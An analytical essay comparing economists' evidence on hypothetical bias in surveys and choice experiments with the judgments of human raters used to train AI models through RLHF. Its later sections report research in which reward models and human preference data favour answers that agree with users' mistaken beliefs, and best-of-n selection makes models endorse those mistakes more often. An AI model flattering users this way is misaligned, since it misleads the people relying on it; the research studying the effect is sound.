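*Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless* (Hausman, 2012) appeared in the same journal issue as Carson's article. Hausman, an economist who had edited the volume of Exxon's conference research, argues that respondents overstate what they would pay, demand far more to give up a good than they would pay to get it, and give answers that depend too little on how much of the good is on offer. He thinks the last problem is the hardest to solve and suspects that many respondents are "inventing their answers on the fly". Until researchers fix all three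 problems, he would give the surveys "zero weight in public decision-making" and leave the decisions to experts and the political process. After an oil spill, for example, a group of trustees could work out what it costs to restore the habitat.

The second charge is the weakest argument against surveys in particular. Carson cites a meta-analysis by Horowitz and McConnell in which the gap between buying and selling prices was similar for hypothetical and real transactions. Economic theory also predicts a wide gap for goods that have no close substitute, because there may be no reasonable sum that makes up for losing them.

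Hausman's alternative also has a gap, since the cost of repairing a habitat doesn't measure what the public would pay to have it intact. Carson gives the extreme case of a company that destroys the wetlands of San Francisco Bay and compensates by restoring prairie in Nebraska. Leaving out passive use also amounts to valuing it at zero, which Carson thinks is almost never right. The OECD quotes Hausman's answer that "no number is still better than a contingent valuation number".

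Carson's confidence also warrants some caution, because Carson led the economic side of the government's damage assessment after the *Exxon Valdez* spill and has run such surveys for public agencies for decades, as the article discloses. Carson writes that the big issues have either been "resolved favorably" for the method or turned out to affect market behaviour as well. Other defenders claim less. *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), a reply to Hausman, presents the debate as still open and argues only that dismissing the method is unwarranted.

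### What the dispute leaves standing

Both sides accept that people tend to name higher amounts when they know their answer has no consequences. They disagree about whether a careful survey can prevent this. The evidence favours Carson, who thinks it can, for goods that can appear on a ballot or that people travel to use. Hausman's suspicion remains largely untested for passive use values that have no vote to compare against. Respondents can react sensibly to price and quantity even when they are working out their answers for the first time during the interview.

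The 1.35 figure is not a suitable discount for raters' judgments in AI training, because it is a ratio of dollar amounts and a rater who picks one of two answers names no amount. If people exaggerated every value by the same factor, their rankings would still be right, but rankings can go wrong when the exaggeration differs between options. Suppose a person would really pay $10 for one good and $8 for another, and overstates the first by a factor of 1.35 and the second by a factor of 2. The survey records $13.50 and $16, which reverses the order. Published ratios range from below 1 to above 25, so such reversals are possible, but the ratios don't show how common they are, because they come from different people answering different questions about different goods. To find out, researchers have to offer people several options at once and check which ones they take when the choice is real.

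## Do hypothetical choices between options predict real ones?

In a discrete choice experiment, people choose repeatedly between described options, and researchers work out from the choices how much each feature matters. No other method in economics is so close to a rater comparing two answers. *The role of sigmoidoscopy in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant chose nine times between two unnamed screening tests. With the features and levels used there, one task could look like this:

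| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer cases | 3 in 1,000 | 8 in 1,000 |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in 1,000 |
| Complications | 2 in 1,000 | None |
| Preparation | Drink 2–4 litres, no solid food | Enema |
| Needs transport home | Almost always | Never |
| Colonoscopy after a positive result | None | 340 in 1,000 |

Participants had to pick one of the two tests in each pair. One of the nine pairs included a plainly worse test to check the quality of the answers. The researchers varied the tests' features from task to task to separate each feature's effect. Nobody does this for a typical pair of AI answers, where the more accurate answer may also be the longer one.

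### From choices to weights

The usual analysis assumes that each option has a utility made up of a weighted sum of its features plus noise:

U = V + ε, where V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is the level of a feature, each w is that feature's weight, and ε covers everything the researcher has not recorded, including moods and mistakes. The person picks the option with the higher U. *Location, location, location* (2022), which reports a choice experiment on COVID-19 vaccination, credits this random utility model to Thurstone and its later extension to McFadden.

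A person therefore chooses A over B when ε_B − ε_A is smaller than V_A − V_B. The most common assumption, as Fifer, Rose and Greaves (2014), in *Hypothetical bias in Stated Choice Experiments*, explain, is that the noise terms are independent and all follow the same extreme value distribution. The difference between two such terms has a logistic distribution, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(λ(V_A − V_B))

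This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with λV as the score. The scale parameter λ, like k in the formula for noisily rational choice, is higher when choices are less noisy.

Suppose a commuter's weights are −0.1 per minute and −0.5 per dollar. Route A takes 30 minutes and has a $1 toll, so V is −3.5. Route B takes 45 minutes and is free, so V is −4.5. With λ at 1, the commuter takes route A 73% of the time. With λ at 0.5, this drops to 62%. The marginal rate of substitution, which is how much of one feature offsets a given amount of another, stays the same. A minute is worth 0.1/0.5 = 20 cents at either scale, because λ cancels out. If the toll rises to $3, the routes have equal V and the commuter takes each half the time, however noisy the choices are.

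Analysts can estimate only the product of λ and each weight from choices, so they usually set λ to 1. The weights from a survey may then be twice those from real behaviour even if people want the same things in both. In RLHF, doubling λ would double every score without changing which answers score higher. This would have the same effect on the trained assistant as halving the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

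### Whether to buy and which to buy

Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, reviewed 57 articles that compared hypothetical choices with more realistic ones. Twelve of the 14 transport studies found significant bias, as did 11 of the 18 consumer studies. Seven of the ten health studies found little or none, and the 15 environmental studies were mixed. The more realistic choices often came from experiments in which one of each person's choices, drawn at random, became binding. Few researchers have been able to observe people who did not know they were being studied.

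Across these fields, many studies found bias in total willingness to pay and in the opt-in rate (the share of people who buy or accept anything), but not in the trade-offs between features. In a 2004 experiment by Lusk and Schroeder, people making hypothetical choices were too ready to buy a steak, but how much more they would pay for a better one showed no significant bias. A later experiment on salmon showed the same pattern.

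A simple version of the model can produce this result. Suppose the price weight is −0.5 per dollar and, ignoring price, the utility gain over buying nothing is 4 units for an ordinary steak and 5 for a better cut. Dividing by 0.5 gives a willingness to pay of $8 and $10. If spending imaginary money makes any purchase more appealing by 1 unit, willingness to pay rises to $10 and $12, and more people say they would buy. The better cut is still worth $2 more because the extra unit applies to both steaks and cancels out when people compare them.

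Hypothetical choices between options can misstate the trade-offs people make in real ones. Transport researchers have repeatedly found that hypothetical choices between saving time and saving money give biased estimates of the value of travel time, often too low. In a laboratory experiment by Krčál and others, the hypothetical and real versions differed only in whether participants actually had to wait and received the money. The hypothetical value of time was 70% of the real one. Haghani and colleagues suggest that people underestimate, while calm, how much they will want to escape an unpleasant situation once they are in it.

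Features that make the chooser look good are another exception. Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter found significant bias in people's marginal willingness to pay for a wildlife campaign, but none for a voucher. In a Japanese-led experiment on food additives, information about taste had more influence when participants had to buy and eat the food, while information about health risks had more influence when the choice was hypothetical. These cases suggest that hypothetical trade-offs are less reliable when people need to experience a feature to know how much it matters to them, or when choosing it is an easy way to appear virtuous or careful.

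It is unclear why health studies do better. Haghani and colleagues speculate that people take questions about their health more seriously than questions about products such as pasta. But *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025) cites a psychological theory that intentions predict behaviour less well when the personal risk is high. The health studies also differ in design. All ten compared hypothetical and more realistic choices made by the same people, who may have tried to be consistent.

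### Votes on Swiss citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet briefly describing each applicant, then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) used these votes to test five survey formats.

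In 2014 they surveyed 1,979 citizens drawn at random from the same municipalities. Each respondent judged invented applicants in ten tasks, in a format assigned at random. The descriptions covered the same seven features as the leaflets: sex, country of origin, age, years in Switzerland, education, language skills and integration. The main analysis included only respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums. The researchers also ran one of the formats with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

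Origin mattered far more than anything else in the real votes. Applicants from Turkey and Yugoslavia were about 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. A high level of education reduced the chance of rejection by only about 3 points. The researchers compared 21 such effects in each survey format with the same effects in the referendums. The errors below are in percentage points.

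| Format | Average error | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 56% |
| Two applicants in text, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 63% |
| Two applicants in a table, must pick one | 4 | 21 | Not possible |
| One applicant in text | 4 | 17 | 72% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 70% |
| Two in a table, must pick one (students and staff) | 7 | 28 | Not possible |

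The average error makes every format look good, because several of the real effects were close to zero and easy to match. The penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants is a harder test. The best format, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, reproduced this penalty almost exactly. Both single-applicant formats greatly understated it, even though the one written as a text description looked most like the real leaflets.

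Hainmueller and colleagues think comparing two applicants made respondents pay more attention. Those who saw pairs spent about 60% more time on the decisions, and fewer of them accepted every applicant. A respondent who accepts everyone adds nothing to the estimated effect of any feature, so a survey with many such respondents will understate every feature's effect. These results are good evidence for showing people two options at once.

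The 2-point result comes from respondents who could accept both applicants or reject both. The evidence is weaker for forced choices between two options, which are what most AI raters make. Respondents who had to pick one applicant also penalised Turkish and Yugoslav origin heavily, but they overstated the advantage of being born in Switzerland by 21 points.

Even the best survey format implied that voters would reject 21% of applicants, well below the real figure of 37%. As with the steaks, respondents' answers better predicted which option people would favour than whether they would say yes at all.

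More than ten years separated the votes from the survey, and respondents had a reason to hide a prejudice that they could express in a secret ballot. Both made success less likely. But the setting also helped in a way that few others could, because the leaflets gave voters a short, fixed set of facts that the researchers could repeat in the survey. Patients choosing a hospital, by contrast, may follow a recommendation that no database records. *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?* (2022) names this as its main limitation, since leaving out a feature can distort the estimated weights of the others.

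The real decision was also unusually similar to a survey question. Swiss voters read a few lines about an applicant and made a choice that mostly affected the applicant, so they were closer to the position of a rater than a user. The result therefore shows that people can judge a description in a survey much as they would in a ballot, but it provides little evidence about whether they can predict how they will feel about an option they have to live with.

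The students and staff did badly, perhaps for a different reason. They penalised German and Austrian applicants rather than Turkish and Yugoslav ones. They may have reported their own views accurately but disagreed with the voters whose behaviour the researchers were trying to predict, in which case rewording the questions would not have helped.

### Predicting what one person will do

A survey can get the average right while getting many individuals wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. To detect this, researchers have to follow the same people from the survey to the real choice, and few have done so.

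Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, compared hypothetical and real vaccination choices among Dutch parents of newborns. Each parent saw four pairs of scenarios for a hepatitis B vaccination and said how likely they would be to vaccinate in the scenario they preferred. The scenarios differed in what parents knew about the risks, who vouched for the vaccine, where a rumour about a sick child came from, and whether friends were vaccinating. Whether friends were vaccinating had the largest influence. The researchers later offered parents the real vaccine and checked the records of 247 children.

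| | Vaccinated | Did not vaccinate |
|---|---|---|
| Survey predicted vaccination | 191 | 33 |
| Survey predicted refusal | 17 | 6 |

The predictions were right for 197 parents, or 80%. But 84% of the parents vaccinated, so anyone who had ignored the survey and predicted that every parent would do so would have been right more often. Given how common vaccination was in both the predictions and the records, chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the predictions cover:

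κ = (0.798 − 0.778) / (1 − 0.778) ≈ 0.09

This is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The survey identified only 6 of the 39 parents who did not take up the offer, the group a health service would most want to find.

The survey may be only partly to blame. An ethics board required the researchers to send parents a letter for their doctor and to stress that insurance covered any harm from the study, which could have put off parents who had meant to accept. The low number of refusals also makes it hard for any method to achieve a high kappa. Still, the study is a reason to examine what produces a high rate of correct predictions. *Location, location, location* says choice experiments have strong external validity, partly because earlier ones had predicted vaccination behaviour, but a meta-analysis cited in the hospital study rates their accuracy for health decisions as moderate.

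Fifer and colleagues tracked the cars of 148 Sydney motorists by GPS for ten weeks. After five weeks of normal driving, each motorist had a sum of money from which the researchers deducted charges that depended on distance, speeding and night driving. Motorists kept whatever remained. They also completed a survey in which they chose between their current driving and two altered versions with lower charges, such as fewer trips or less speeding. Half took the survey before the GPS study and half after it.

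The researchers then classified each driver as biased or not under seven rules. One rule counted drivers as biased if a model built from the survey gave less than a 50% chance to the change they made. Depending on the rule, between one in five and one in two drivers were classified as biased. These figures probably include some people who had answered accurately. The researchers treated changes in driving between the two periods as deliberate responses to the charges, but an illness or a holiday would also change how far someone drove.

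There is little sign that the method has become more accurate with practice. *Conjoint Analysis* (2022), a review of this family of methods in health care, cites an analysis of more than 2,000 commercial studies in which validity did not improve over time.

### Ranking features and pricing them

Many marketing researchers prefer choice tasks to direct questions about price because they think choosing among products resembles shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt tested this view in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (2020), a meta-analysis of 115 comparisons between hypothetical and real willingness to pay. On average, people overstated what they would pay by 21%. For an everyday product, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% when researchers ask for a price directly and 19% when they infer it from choices. For speciality goods, which take more effort to find and compare,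 the figures are 28% and 40%.

The gap of about 10 percentage points remained when Schmidt and Bijmolt changed their statistical model. But only 30 of the 115 comparisons used choice-based methods, and Murphy and colleagues' earlier meta-analysis had suggested that choice formats reduce the bias. It is therefore still unclear which method gives the more accurate price.

Even if direct questions are better for prices, this does not conflict with the Swiss result. To get a price from choices, researchers usually calculate the price at which buying the product is as attractive as buying nothing. That price depends on how people compare buying with not buying, which hypothetical choices often predict poorly. Hainmueller and colleagues' survey did best at estimating the effect of each feature on the verdict, but it missed the overall rejection rate by 16 points.

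A dollar figure also depends on the weight people give to price. If people care less about price when spending imaginary money, its weight in the steak example might shrink from 0.5 to 0.4 per dollar. The better cut would still be worth 1 unit of utility more than the ordinary one, but the premium would rise from $2 to $2.50. The dollar value of every other feature would also rise by 25%, so their order would stay the same. Schmidt and Bijmolt's explanations would have a similar effect. People may make their first choice almost at random and then stay consistent with it, or they may notice which product is cheaper without considering whether the prices are reasonable. Either way, their choices can look orderly and still imply the wrong price.

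That order is reliable only if the hypothetical setting affects the features about equally, which it did not in the food experiment. Forcing people to pick one of two options removes the comparison with buying nothing, but uneven effects can still distort the order.

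## Which parts of hypothetical bias carry over to raters?

Hypothetical bias affects AI training only if it changes which of two answers a rater picks. Raters name no price and buy nothing, so some of the distortions economists have measured may not affect their choices. In a companion paper to their review, Haghani and colleagues collected the explanations researchers have offered for the bias: respondents bear no cost, want to look good, are unfamiliar with the item they are valuing, have no way to decline, or doubt that their answers will change anything. Economists have not agreed on how much each contributes. All five have some counterpart in rating work, but a cause that raises a rater's valuation of both answers equally doesn't change which one the rater picks.

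### What a comparison cancels

A simple model separates the harmless distortions from the harmful ones. Suppose a rater's judgment of an answer is

judged value = α·u + c + b·φ

Here u is the answer's value to the user, and α, a positive number, stretches or shrinks it. The constant c is a general inflation that applies to every answer. φ marks a feature such as an agreeable tone (1 if the answer has it, 0 if not), and b is the weight the rater gives that feature beyond whatever it is worth to the user. The difference between answers A and B is then

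α(u_A − u_B) + b(φ_A − φ_B)

The inflation c has dropped out, which fits Haghani and colleagues' finding across many studies that hypothetical choices misstated total willingness to pay but not trade-offs. Like the scale parameter λ, α changes how confidently raters choose but not which answer most of them favour. The last term remains whenever only one answer has the feature.

Suppose a candid answer is worth 2.0 to the user and an agreeable one 1.6. The table shows the result of applying the Bradley–Terry formula to these values for a user and three kinds of rater.

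| Judge | Candid answer | Agreeable answer | Chance of choosing the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, judging by value alone | 2.0 | 1.6 | 60% |
| Rater who adds 1 to everything (c = 1) | 3.0 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Rater who exaggerates value (α = 1.35) | 2.70 | 2.16 | 63% |
| Rater who favours an agreeable tone (b = 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 40% |

The factor of 1.35 is the median overstatement from Murphy and colleagues' cash experiments, and applying it to both answers doesn't change their order. But raters' taste for an agreeable tone reverses the order, and they now choose the agreeable answer 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to their choices would score that answer 0.4 higher. With the weak KL penalty from the earlier example (β = 0.1), training could shift an even mix of the two styles to 98% agreeable.

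The reversal depends on the answers being close in value. If the candid answer were worth 2 points more instead of 0.4, raters with the same taste would still choose it 77% of the time, compared with 88% for users. This kind of bias is therefore most harmful when both answers are decent, and much less so when one is plainly bad.

Carelessness has a different effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats a careless label as a coin flip. If a fifth of all labels were coin flips, the user's 60% would become 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. More coin flips would bring the figure closer to 50% but never below it, so with enough labels the better answer would still win a majority.

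*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* hypothesizes that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, for instance towards answers that offer quick emotional validation. This may be worse than tired raters guessing, because if many raters shift in the same direction, averaging does not remove the error. Agreement checks would also miss it, since the raters agree with one another. The paper proposes a way to test the hypothesis but reports no measurements. It also acknowledges that most public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, and much less from people who compare answers.

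### Costs that only the user bears

Survey respondents who don't have to spend real money are tempted to say yes to a purchase. Raters don't spend money either, but they must pick one of two answers, so they have no purchase to say yes to. But answers can also burden users in ways that don't involve money. A user who wanted one line has to read through a page, and a user who follows bad advice has to deal with the result.

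A rater's own workload does not depend on which answer wins, because the rater has to read both before choosing. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) reprints an investigation by the journalist Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former raters of Google's AI. One of them had 30 minutes for each task at first, and later 15, to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each. Length was a burden to this rater, but picking the longer answer would not have added to the work.

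Raters may therefore give too little weight to reading time, just as survey respondents may give too little weight to price. In the model, this is a positive b on length. I infer this from how the job works. If long answers do win too often, it could be for other reasons, such as raters taking length as a sign of effort.

### Looking good to whoever is watching

People in surveys sometimes choose the option that makes them seem generous or responsible. *Unraveling hypothetical bias in discrete choice experiments* (Menapace and Raffaelli, 2020) provides the clearest evidence that this distorts some features more than others. It compared grocery shoppers' hypothetical choices with their actual purchases. Some questions asked about the respondent's own choices, and others asked about other people's. Respondents gain little credit by saying that somebody else would buy the virtuous product.

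Menapace and Raffaelli found evidence that signalling, or choosing in order to make an impression, was a source of bias in the direct questions. It affected public attributes, the features of a product that benefit people other than the buyer. This is a bias of the b·φ kind, since it raises the appeal only of products with a particular feature. They also identified a second source of bias: people misperceive their own values or those of others. This error affected both public and private attributes, and it persisted when the questions were indirect.

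Haghani and colleagues describe an earlier study by Lusk and Norwood that supports the same conclusion. Participants said they would pay more than other people would for goods such as organic beef and environmentally friendly dishwashing liquid.

A rater's audience is the employer or a colleague who reviews the same task. Choosing answers with warnings, polite phrasing or a recommendation to see a professional might make the rater look conscientious to them. A rater might therefore hesitate to choose a blunt answer about a sensitive subject even when it is more useful. This too is an inference, because the shoppers in the grocery study did not rate AI assistants.

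The grocery study also gives a reason to expect less signalling from raters. A rater who considers "which answer would help this user?" is answering an indirect question, and indirect questions reduced the shoppers' bias, though they did not remove it. The second source of error carries over more easily, because a rater can sincerely misjudge what strangers want from an assistant.

### Judging the unfamiliar

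Survey respondents often have to imagine a good they have never used, such as self-driving cars, an example from Haghani and colleagues. A rater may have similar trouble imagining the user. Whether an answer about a frightening diagnosis is too long or too cold depends partly on the reader's emotional state, and calm people are bad at predicting such states.

Raters may also lack knowledge of the subject. According to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*, Google told Gemini's raters to stop skipping questions outside their expertise, and let them skip only when text was missing or when harmful content required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping had been a way of passing the task to someone who knew more. Another rater, in Bansal's investigation, described having to check answers on astrophysics and mathematics for accuracy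 with "no knowledge" of either.

In the model, a rater's ignorance lowers α, because the rater sees less of the difference in value. This does not by itself favour either answer, but it gives more influence to surface features such as layout, grammar and tone, which a rater can assess without understanding the cardiology. With α at 1, the candid answer in the example loses its lead once b exceeds 0.4. With α at 0.5, it loses its lead once b exceeds 0.2. A bias too small to change an expert's judgment could therefore decide a novice's. This follows from the model and nobody has measured it on these raters, though it would help explain why NVIDIA required raters of science questions to hold a relevant degree.

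### No way to choose neither

Many surveys include an option to buy nothing or keep things as they are. Without it, respondents who dislike everything on offer still have to pick something. Ladenburg and Olsen tested how much this option matters by reminding respondents at every choice that they could decline. The reminder significantly changed the total amount people would pay for a public good but had little effect on the trade-offs between features. This suggests that having no option to decline mostly inflates c, which cancels out in a comparison. But in an experiment on novel foods by Alemu and Olsen, a similar reminder also reduced or eliminated the bias in the value of individual features.

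Pairwise rating often leaves out this option. NVIDIA's scale had no zero, so its raters had to favor one answer. Developers therefore can't tell when a rater found both answers bad or equally good, but the label still shows which answer a rater preferred after careful thought. Raters who see no difference that matters are a greater problem. They may choose at random, which adds noise, or by tone, which adds bias, and the recorded label looks the same either way.

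### When an honest answer is worth giving

Of the causes of hypothetical bias, doubt about whether an answer will change anything has the most developed theory. Richard Carson, the defender of contingent valuation, worked out the theory with the economist Theodore Groves. In *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, Carson and Groves (2011) call a question consequential if respondents think their answers might influence a decision they care about, and inconsequential if the answers have no chance of influencing the decision or respondents do not care about it.

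The vote on tugs for oil tankers shows the reasoning. Suppose the programme is worth $50 to a household, the tax is $30, and a yes raises the chance of the programme by δ. Saying yes then changes the household's expected benefit by

δ × ($50 − $30) = δ × $20

This is positive for any δ above zero, even one in a million. If the programme were worth only $20 to the household, the result would be −$10 × δ, and the household would do better to say no. So an honest answer is best as long as δ is above zero. When δ is zero, every answer has the same result, and economic theory gives no basis for predicting what people will say.

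The argument also requires that there be only two options, because with three a respondent may abandon a favourite that has no chance of winning. Payment must be compulsory for everyone if the proposal passes. And the answer must not influence anything else the respondent cares about. A shopper who would like a new product on the shelves has a reason to exaggerate interest in it, and a shopper asked about an existing product has a reason to seem less willing to pay, in the hope of a lower price.

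*Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits* (Carson, Groves and colleagues, 2004) tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson. Visitors voted in groups on a ticket stub from the baseball game in which Cal Ripken Jr. broke the record for consecutive games played. If the vote passed, everyone in the group would get a stub and pay a fixed price for it. Otherwise, nobody would get one. The researchers varied the chance that the vote would count. According to Carson and Groves's summary, the share voting yes did not depend on this chance as long as it was above zero, but the votes overstated demand when it was zero. The votes also changed when the researchers linked them to another way of getting a stub.

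Carson's doubts about purely hypothetical experiments rest on this theory. Those experiments may be more relevant to rating work, because a rater can be closer to the zero-influence condition than a voter is. One person Bansal interviewed, who had worked on five projects including Gemini, had "no idea where it was going". Even a rater who knows that a label will help train a model is one of many, and other people will use the result. Under the theory, such a rater has little or no material reason to judge honestly. The rater may still judge honestly, since people also work carefully out of habit, pride or concern for strangers, as did the rater who pictured someone learning of a cancer diagnosis.

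Rating work departs furthest from the theory on the condition that an answer must influence nothing else, because labels can affect the rater's own pay and standing. The worker who had been on five projects chose whichever response best fitted the guidelines, and other raters then received the same case. If they disagreed, they met, and by her account the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. These raters earned hourly wages, starting at $16 for generalists, so a single label did not set their pay, but other projects attach bonuses to labels.

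Such incentives are harmless when guidelines describe what users need, or when a rater's honest opinion is also the best guess at what colleagues will say, but they do harm when a rater has noticed something the others will miss. Suppose a rater with medical training sees that the more polished of two answers gives a wrong dose, and expects 70% of colleagues to overlook it. With a bonus of 10 cents for matching a colleague's choice, the polished answer earns 7 cents on average and the correct one 3 cents, so the rater earns less on average by using the expertise that made the judgment valuable. The numbers are invented, but the example fits Carson and colleagues' theory, in which a respondent who can influence a second outcome will take it into account.

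Checks against known answers do not depend on colleagues. In an experiment in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 paid annotators each completed nine comparisons, two of which had known answers, and could earn a bonus for getting both right. Those who did were also more accurate on the other seven, so the checks helped identify careful raters. Because the experiment offered everyone the bonus, it does not show how much the money improved their work. Accuracy on a preference dataset also means matching a recorded label, which may differ from what a user would want.

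Zawojska and others found that respondents who believed more strongly that a survey would influence policy were willing to pay more for renewable energy, while those who believed more strongly that they would have to pay were willing to pay less. A rater who will never have to act on the answers, but knows that the public will read them, has the first belief without the second, and so may lean towards whatever seems responsible, including caution that a user would find excessive. This evidence comes from households choosing energy policies, so applying it to raters is an inference.

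### Where the analogy fails

A rater reads the same words that the user would read, and can judge directly whether an explanation is clear or a joke is funny. A survey respondent who reads that a steak is tender, or that a programme will save a stretch of coast, has to imagine the rest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) criticise rating data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, but concede that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences. They expect many judgments to be sound where one answer is clearly better. Reading may be most of what a user does with a poem or a summary, but the value of a training plan or a tax strategy depends on later events, and the rater has seen only the description.

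Raters also don't buy anything, so when they choose between two free answers, they can't overstate what they would pay or agree too hastily to a purchase. The cash experiments therefore don't give an estimate of b. Most of the strategic motives also disappear, because a rater has no toll road to oppose and no price to bring down.

The setting is also less hypothetical than it seems, because raters are doing a real job and making real judgments, though about someone else's problem. Some of the gap between raters and users therefore comes from errors in judging on another person's behalf, which making the task feel more real would not remove. Paid raters can also have training, relevant qualifications and time to look things up, which a shopper stopped in a mall usually lacks.

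Another difference is that having a stake may make one kind of bias worse for AI answers, whereas economists treat a choice with real stakes as the better guide to what people want. On the debate that Lambert mentions, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* conjectures that people who judge answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do. If this is right, b for an agreeable tone is larger for users giving a thumbs-up than for raters. The paper does not test this conjecture.

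### What tests on raters can establish

Some evidence for the b·φ term comes from AI training. Sharma and others found that human preference data favored answers that match a user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* tested publicly available reward models for the same preference. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, the researchers generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average.

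The tilt also predicted behaviour. The researchers had a model write several responses to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses made the model endorse the user's mistake more often on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and correct it more often on the others.

The scores favoured correction on most questions, so value to the user usually outweighed tone, at least where value meant getting a fact right. The experiment also measured reward models rather than people, and a reward model may score a false answer highly because it cannot identify the true one, even if raters' tastes played no part.

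Even the result from human data shows only that people who compare answers favour agreement, not that they do so because they have no stake in the outcome. Users might favour it just as much, or more. Testing whether the missing stake matters would take an experiment in which people judge the same pair of answers with and without something of their own at risk, as the visitors in Tucson did with their ticket stubs. None of these studies of raters included that comparison.

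## Do raters have a preference to report?

Economists who study hypothetical bias usually assume that people have a true preference and that the survey fails to capture it. Many psychologists argue instead that people often have no settled preference until someone asks for one, and that the question helps shape what they say. If raters have no settled preference between two answers before they are asked, a more realistic task would not uncover one.

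### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many respondents seemed to answer without having an opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this research to AI training, explain that people may give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Results can change dramatically when a survey adds a "don't know" option.

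In other cases people do form a view, but only on the spot, from whatever seems relevant. The psychologist Paul Slovic called this the construction of preference. In a 1971 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the bet they were more likely to win but put a higher price on the other. Naming a price seems to draw attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. Someone with a fixed ranking of the bets wouldn't give both answers, except by mistake.

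Constructed preferences can do more harm in training than non-attitudes, because raters who build their opinions from the same layout may all lean the same way, while the random picks that come from non-attitudes mostly add noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a constructed preference can still be useful. They would say a rater who picks answer A in 75% of settings has a weak preference for A, and the Bradley–Terry model would give A a lead of ln 3, or about 1.1. But the model would give A the same lead if it won 75% of the time because it usually appeared first.

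### Two answers side by side, or one alone

Hsee (1996) asked people what they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one of them offered $24 for the intact dictionary and $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered more for the larger, torn one.

Hsee and colleagues (1999) call these two situations separate and joint evaluation, and explain the reversal by how easy each feature is to judge. Anyone can judge a torn cover on its own, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little effect until they can compare it with another.

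Raters usually compare answers side by side (joint evaluation), while users usually see only one (separate evaluation). Suppose one answer about a week in Lisbon lists 14 sights in no particular order, and another lists nine, grouped by neighbourhood. Side by side, 14 sights look better than nine. A user who gets only one of the answers has no reason to count the sights, but will notice on the first day if they are scattered across the city.

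*Distinction Bias* (Hsee and Zhang, 2004) describes a similar mismatch in everyday life, where people often compare options when they choose but then live with only one. In a 2021 replication by Anvari, Olsen and colleagues, *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, people who compared scenarios overestimated how much happier they would be to sell 160 books than 80, but they did not overestimate the difference between scenarios that differed in kind. FORRT, which catalogues replications, records the overall outcome as mixed. If the pattern carries over to raters, it should mainly affect features that vary in amount, such as length or the number of examples.

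Comparison can also correct mistakes. In Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one, which was plainly the better deal. A user who asks about taking two medicines together may be satisfied with an answer that omits a dangerous interaction, but a rater who sees the interaction mentioned in the other answer will notice the omission. Separate evaluation is closer to the user's experience of reading an answer, but joint evaluation may be better at identifying what is in the user's interest.

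No one appears to have published a direct test in which raters compare two AI answers and users receive only one. In the closest study, *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), people scored single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, chose between pairs, with ties allowed. The scores and choices agreed on only 41% of 500 pairs. Ties account for much of the mismatch, since a pair with equal scores counted as inconsistent if the rater chose a winner. Where both methods produced a winner, they disagreed about a third of the time.

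Part of that third may be ordinary disagreement between people, because raters also disagreed when they all made pairwise choices. It is also unclear which features matter more to raters when they compare answers than when they score them. According to the abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but favoured accuracy when comparing pairs, yet in the paper's worked example the denser answer wins the comparison and gets the lower score. The chosen answers were no longer than the rejected ones, which is evidence against the idea that comparison favours length. However, the model could write at most 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, so the answers could not differ much in length.

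The effect of format was clearer when Bansal and colleagues tested trained systems. When people compared answers in pairs, the win rate against a reference model was 11.2 percentage points higher for a system trained on pairwise data than for the starting model, and 5.3 points higher for a system trained on scores. When people scored each answer alone, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points respectively. A developer who both trains and tests with pairs may therefore overestimate how much better the assistant will seem to a user who sees one answer at a time. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) reports that pairwise comparison amplifies the biases of AI judges.

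### When the same rater gives different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues sort the responses in preference data into four types.

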